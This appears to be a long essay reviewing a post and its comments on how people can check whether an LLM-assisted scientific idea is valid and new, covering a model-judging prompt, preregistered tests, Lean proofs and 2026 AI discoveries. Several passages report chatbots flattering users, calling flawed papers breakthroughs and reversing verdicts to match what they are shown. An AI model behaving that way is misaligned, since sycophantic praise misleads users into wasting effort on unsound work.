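Justis Mills disagrees most sharply. He thinks a prompt can make a model harsher but not more sensitive to quality. The slop text gives this some support, because the verdict turned hostile when the model was prompted to look for cranks. Mills adds that LLMs know the basics of almost every field but are poor on fine details at the frontier, so they become unreliable just where a user tries to do something original.

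Some commenters are equally doubtful. One calls the post "pretty useless" and says that current technology cannot tell good ideas from bad. The commenter had expected the prompt to push models towards a negative verdict, and took other readers' results as a sign that the models still flattered them. Another switches models often and almost never gives them any history, but still gets fooled about twice a week, because a model shown any idea tends to start making it work. If that experience is typical, asking a model that has not seen the idea solves only part of the problem.

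eggsyntax concedes that the prompt is imperfect, describes it as the best that a limited amount of time allowed, and offers to replace the post with a pointer to something better. But eggsyntax is also asking less of the models than Mills supposes. The check is meant as a first pass for work that fails as science on any reasonable definition, such as a theory that adds together quantities with different units. Spotting that requires only the basics, which Mills agrees LLMs know. Mills's objection is much stronger against using the check to confirm a breakthrough, because a theory without elementary mistakes can still be wrong in ways that only a specialist would notice.

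Another commenter would rather engage with the model's arguments than decide beforehand how much its answer should count. This commenter thinks the person behind the project should try to repair any part the model criticises, and adds that the model may have misunderstood the work if it is complex. eggsyntax replies that people who have been fooled already have plenty of feedback on details. They lack an assessment of the whole project, and they can easily dismiss an unwelcome one if they haven't committed in advance to giving it weight.

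The two approaches are compatible. To accept an overall verdict, the user has to trust the model's judgement, and deciding early how much weight to give the verdict makes it harder to explain away. The user can often check a specific objection without that trust. The ageing essay's author could look up how long naked mole rats live, whatever they thought of Claude as a judge.

The same commenter also warns that the check might reject a real discovery. Experts may have neglected a promising idea because it looks foolish, and models may give the benefit of the doubt only to ideas that sound clever. eggsyntax finds discouraging a future Richard Feynman "horrifying", but says that in practice models using the prompt still try to give projects the benefit of the doubt. The trials fit that description, but they included no known breakthrough, so they didn't test whether a model would reject one.

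### Asking for prior work

Novelty is easier to check than validity, but the prompt's question about it is poorly framed. The commenter who wanted to engage with arguments points out that models readily answer yes when a user asks whether something is new. They recommend asking a model with web search to look for prior work. In their experience, models tend not to report that they found nothing, so when one does, that is a better sign of novelty than a yes. If the search finds a paper, the user can open it and compare it with the idea.

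*We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), a blog post by a physicist, shows the difference this can make. Steve Hsu, another physicist, had published a paper on whether nonlinear changes to quantum theory can be compatible with special relativity. Its main idea came from GPT-5. According to the blog post, Nicolas Gisin and Joe Polchinski had answered the question in 1990 by showing that such changes would allow signals to travel faster than light. Gemini 3.0 called Hsu's paper a breakthrough until the blogger mentioned this earlier work, then immediately changed its verdict. GPT-5.1 recognised without help that the paper contributed nothing new.

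The physicist later came to think the bigger problem was that the paper's test does not apply to the theories it is supposed to be about, which no model noticed. Hsu disagrees, replying that the paper's conditions may be more powerful than the physicist thinks and that the question still deserves attention. Gemini's reversal is revealing whoever is right, because the paper had not changed between the two verdicts.

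The physicist had a similar experience with a paper in *Nature* claiming that classical gravity can produce entanglement, a quantum link between particles. Models tended to praise the paper and could not find its errors, even when told it had at least two significant ones. They agreed that it was fatally flawed when shown a critique that the physicist had co-written. A model's praise for a theory or agreement with a criticism is therefore weak evidence that the theory or criticism is correct.

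A search can also miss earlier work, because a theory written in invented vocabulary may share no keywords with the work it repeats. However, the physicist finds LLMs very good at locating papers when the user doesn't know what to search for. For the ageing essay, a commenter who remembered hearing a similar idea at conferences searched and soon found an article on ageing as a protection against cancer. That supports Claude's low score for novelty.

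An idea can also be new and correct without mattering to anyone. One commenter who reviews conference papers often sees results like this. Another would ask the model which field needs the problem solved and what that field's experts would object to. eggsyntax left importance out of the prompt because it is harder to judge objectively than validity or novelty.

### The missing measurement

The three rejected posts are too few to measure how often the prompt lets bad work through. A prompt that wrongly passed a third of bad posts would still have about a 30 per cent chance of rejecting three in a row (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). The trials also included no discovery known to be real, so they can't show how often the prompt would reject one.

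A proper test would need claims already known to be true or false, all written in the same style so that polish did not give the answer away. The true ones would have to be too recent to be in the models' training data. Researchers could then run the prompt on every claim, with and without the disguise, and measure what share of the true claims and what share of the false ones the models approved. Those two rates would give the likelihood ratio, which a user needs to decide, before reading a model's answer, how much weight to give it.

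## The second and third checks: testing the idea and showing it to others

A well-designed experiment can give much stronger evidence than a model's opinion, because a false idea is very unlikely to pass it. eggsyntax considers this second check more important than the first, though it takes more work.

The user first turns the idea into a specific, quantitative hypothesis, ideally a sentence or two long, and designs an experiment that would disprove it if it were false. The user then preregisters the prediction and the planned analysis, which means recording them before the experiment produces any data. Anyone can do this for free on the Open Science Framework, a website for researchers. eggsyntax tells readers to test predictions that existing theories don't share, since a result that every theory predicts favours none of them. Anyone who can't afford the experiment should narrow the hypothesis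 to something they can test.

eggsyntax admits that people often spend years learning to do this well, but thinks an imperfect test is much better than none, unless it could never have refuted the idea's main claims.

### A worked example

One commenter couldn't see how anyone could believe in a major computer science breakthrough without having run an algorithm that does something impressive, such as sorting in a new way.

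Suppose a chatbot has told a user that their method of sorting numbers is revolutionary. No result could contradict that. A testable version would predict that the user's program sorts ten million random whole numbers in at most 80 per cent of the time the fastest existing program takes. The user would write all the programs in the same language, run them on the same computer and time them on the same 30 lists. Before the first run, the user would record the code, the existing programs chosen for comparison, the number of lists and the decision to compare median times. The prediction would fail if the user's program sorted any list wrongly or if its median time was more than 80 per cent of the fastest existing program's.

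The choice of existing methods to test against matters a lot. Quicksort, a standard textbook sorting method, compares pairs of items. Radix sort, which is also decades old, distributes numbers by their digits and is often faster on long lists of whole numbers. A user who tested only against quicksort could reinvent radix sort and mistake it for a discovery.

Recording the plan stops the user from trying many kinds of list and reporting the best result. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of showing a false advantage, 20 independent comparisons have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one.

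Some claims can be disproved without running a program. For example, a chatbot would be wrong to claim that a method can sort a million different items using only yes-or-no comparisons, and never more than ten million of them. The items can start in 1,000,000! (one million factorial) possible orders, and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain. Any such method must therefore sometimes make at least log₂(1,000,000!) comparisons, or about 18.5 million.

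The user also has to understand the test. Allan Brooks ran code he couldn't read, and Epoch AI's pilot experiment produced a false finding because GPT-6 Astra had set it up badly. A commenter from Coordinal, which builds AI agents for research, says the company tells its agents to assume that any surprising result comes from a bug and to look for that bug. The commenter adds that this isn't enough by itself.

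The commenter who suggested the sorting example once believed they had solved P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Their method turned a hard logic puzzle into an easy one, but the two weren't equivalent, and converting the easy puzzle's solution back was as hard as solving the original. They now think the best protection is to attempt several hard problems and fail clearly at them.

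### Writing it up

Even if an idea passes the first two checks, eggsyntax thinks there is "a pretty good chance" that it isn't both valid and new. The third check is to ask other people. The user writes the shortest and simplest version of the hypothesis they can, briefly explains which tests it passed, and links to the preregistration, the raw data, the analysis and the model's verdict from the first check, inviting readers to repeat that check. One sentence on why the result matters is enough, because scientists who are flooded with such claims take them less seriously when the author dwells on their importance. If nobody responds, eggsyntax advises making the text clearer and shorter and trying again.

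A summary can be too short. eggsyntax originally included a footnote with a letter by GPT-5 introducing Einstein's special relativity as if to a sceptical audience. A commenter objected that the letter contained no equations and that four of its five claims were known, in exact form, before Einstein. They also pointed out that such a letter is no harder to write for a false theory than for a true one. eggsyntax dropped the footnote. A short summary therefore needs to include something that would be hard to produce for a false theory, such as an equation the reader can check or a link to the data.

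Experts often want the main idea before the details. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours checking every step of a difficult manuscript as a graduate student in 1985. When Fortnow began to present the steps, the adviser, Michael Sipser, asked instead for the intuition behind the proof, which Fortnow could not give. Fortnow now reads every new proof assuming it is wrong until convinced otherwise, so an amateur who meets the same skepticism is not necessarily facing prejudice.

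Another commenter would contact researchers earlier, with a polite email that shows one or two small pieces of work and asks what to do next. They think relationships grow from many small exchanges and don't require much preparation. This could work well for a modest question, but with a claimed breakthrough it would leave the checking to a stranger who may already have dozens of similar emails.

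### When the idea fails

eggsyntax warns that losing a theory after so much work can be a serious emotional blow, and tells readers to be gentle with themselves and to keep trying to contribute. The practical lesson is to look for a falsifiable prediction, and try to refute it, much earlier next time. The post also leaves room for speculation, as long as people know when they are exploring and don't present a half-formed idea as a scientific claim.

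### Objections to the second check

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, calls the second check the weakest part of the essay because scientists also do observational studies, fit formulas to data and build instruments, often without a hypothesis. A theory that makes the same predictions as the leading one can still be an advance if it is simpler. Steiner fears that readers will feel eggsyntax is bludgeoning them with unrealistic standards.

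Steiner thinks the four steps are a good way to persuade scientists who would otherwise scoff. But Steiner would ask, more broadly, that anyone claiming an advance know the state of the art in the field and have worked hard to make the idea useful to other scientists. For most LLM-assisted theories, that means making the idea precise and comparing it with the leading theory on existing data.

eggsyntax agrees with most of this but does not want to tell readers that they may not need a hypothesis or an experiment, because those who have been fooled would assume that the exception applied to them. Many of the theories eggsyntax has read are loose descriptions that could never yield a concrete prediction, and the check is mainly there to make their authors notice this.

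Steiner's standard would be hard for such authors to avoid. Someone with a new theory of gravity can test it without a telescope, because astronomers have published the speeds at which stars orbit in many galaxies. The theory still has to predict those speeds numerically, and do so better than existing theories. However, the user can keep adjusting the theory until it fits the old data. Setting some galaxies aside for a final test helps prevent this, although the chatbot may have been trained on their data.

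Passing the second check doesn't make a result important either. One commenter borrows an example from Larry McEnerney, who lectures on scientific writing, of a claim that is new and falsifiable but worthless: "There are 20 people in this classroom." The commenter also notes that universities award doctorates in theoretical physics for work that makes no falsifiable predictions. eggsyntax treats importance as outside the post's scope, but the third check still requires a sentence about it, so the user has to consider it before contacting anyone.

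A field doesn't always judge importance fairly. One commenter worked in an educational technology laboratory where some professors studied online schools. After Britain's Open University opened, those professors began criticising it, and the commenter thought they were looking for a way to treat its work as uninteresting.

### A reader who carried on

The commenter thehyperneticprince, who felt crushed by the list of warning signs but carried on with their project, was working in the style of early cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. They point out that Darwin's theory was immediately valuable because it explained existing observations, and that W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, worked largely by observation and reasoning. They accept that both were outliers, but think an LLM could have helped the two men organise their notes.

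The experts they wrote to never answered. They wouldn't publish their ideas informally in case the ideas were good, and they couldn't bring themselves to abandon them. They finally decided to prepare a paper for peer review, because reviewers would have to make a good-faith attempt to evaluate it. They worry that the advice could discourage sensible ideas, but they share eggsyntax's reluctance to add exceptions to it, since the people who most need the warning are the least likely to accept it.

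One person's account shows that a warning can leave someone stuck for months if they have no realistic way to reach an expert. It doesn't show how often the post discourages good work or whether this project was sound.

Peer review may not catch bad work. Steve Hsu's disputed paper, built on an idea from GPT-5, appeared in the journal *Physics Letters B*. In *Theoretical Physics Slop* (2025), Peter Woit fears that similar papers will overwhelm the field because it has no mechanism for recognising bad work. A commenter there reports that a large publisher has begun using AI to generate referees' reports. If so, the author would again be relying on a chatbot's approval.

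### AI discoveries in 2026

When adding the note defending the use of LLMs in science, eggsyntax could cite only a few cases in which LLMs had come up with new ideas. One commenter believed they couldn't come up with any.

The results of 2026 have settled that dispute in eggsyntax's favour. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The company's AI had solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it tried. Since a leading laboratory fails this often with an unreleased model, someone using an ordinary chatbot should expect to fail even more often. These successes are also weak evidence of how often people without research training get real results.

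The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis later that month shows how an AI discovery can become credible within days. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* on-off switches to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three switches. Trying every setting takes up to $2^n$ attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed *c* greater than zero, which means the time grows exponentially with *n*.

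Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. The fraction multiplying *n* in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*, which refutes the hypothesis. It shrinks very slowly, though. Ignoring the unspecified constant that the *O* stands for, it is about 0.97 for a million switches and still 0.66 for $2^{100}$. The claim is about what happens as *n* grows without limit, so settling it required a proof rather than a speed test like the one for sorting.

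OpenAI published its proof with a computer-checked version. Anthropic released its own paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, and Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams had agreed to study OpenAI's proof. Fortnow had not verified the proof himself but already thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as "toast".

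None of this depended on a chatbot's opinion of its own work. An amateur can't arrange for a second laboratory to reproduce a result, but can publish a complete argument that others can check and simplify. Even OpenAI needed help with the writing. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) cites a *Science* report that OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it.

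A chatbot's claim to have solved a famous problem is not credible just because AI has succeeded with others. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Fortnow does not expect AI to settle P versus NP soon.

### Machine-checked proof

The post exempts pure mathematics from the second check. eggsyntax suggests that mathematicians seek feedback elsewhere but doesn't feel qualified to say where. Machine-checked proof now fills much of this gap. The mathematician, or an AI model, writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before.

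Until recently, large proofs took teams of volunteers a long time to translate into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote a complete Lean proof of that theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Most amateurs' proofs would be far shorter, so it is now reasonable to ask an AI model to formalise one.

Professionals already wait for Lean to check their proofs. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that when the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced new results on fluid equations in September, he held one back because its Lean verification had not finished. Waiting is sensible because unformalised proofs can contain errors. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code. Three of the papers without it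 have since been retracted because of a sign error.

Failure to produce a Lean proof doesn't show that a theorem is false. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a simple computation that obviously runs quickly, though proving this in Lean is very complicated. AI may soon overcome such difficulties. Before Fortnow published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result he had used to illustrate the problem.

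A checker verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the author intends. Suppose the inventor of the sorting method proves in Lean that the program's output is always in order. That theorem would also hold for a program that always returns an empty list, so the statement must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. A user who lets a chatbot write both the statement and the proof could easily miss this omission. Xena therefore recommends testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on it.

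The same question arose for the 3-SAT proofs. Anthropic warned in its documentation, which Novaknown quotes, that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says", and it kept the file with the formal statement short so that people could read it. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly slower running time than its paper, but still refutes the hypothesis. Both companies' Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, whereas the papers used a model of an ordinary computer. In November, Carlos Toledo, an independent programmer, reported machine checks that connected the two.

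Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or important, so it will accept a proof that two plus two is four. It can't show that a physical theory describes the world either, because it checks only what follows from the theory's assumptions. A user who believes they have explained dark matter still needs to test the explanation against observations.

### Reviewers' limited time

AI has made papers much easier to produce, but people still have to decide which ones deserve attention. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, say that authors can now use AI to make progress on important problems without understanding them. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027 if growth continued. The public list shows 1,665, despite a new limit of five per author. The total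 can still grow under that limit if more authors submit.

New rules in the STOC call for papers require every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the submission. Authors may use AI but must disclose substantive use. They must also submit a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the paper and what it adds to earlier work. AI may help with the slides, but the presentation must reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

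Outsiders can therefore no longer count on peer review to get them a full reading, which thehyperneticprince hoped it would. The video rule is a useful way to rehearse for eggsyntax's third check, since anyone can try explaining their idea aloud for 20 minutes without the chatbot. But the rule may penalise people for reasons unrelated to how well they understand their work. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Fortnow worries that it will hurt authors who aren't native English speakers and strengthen reviewers' unconscious biases.
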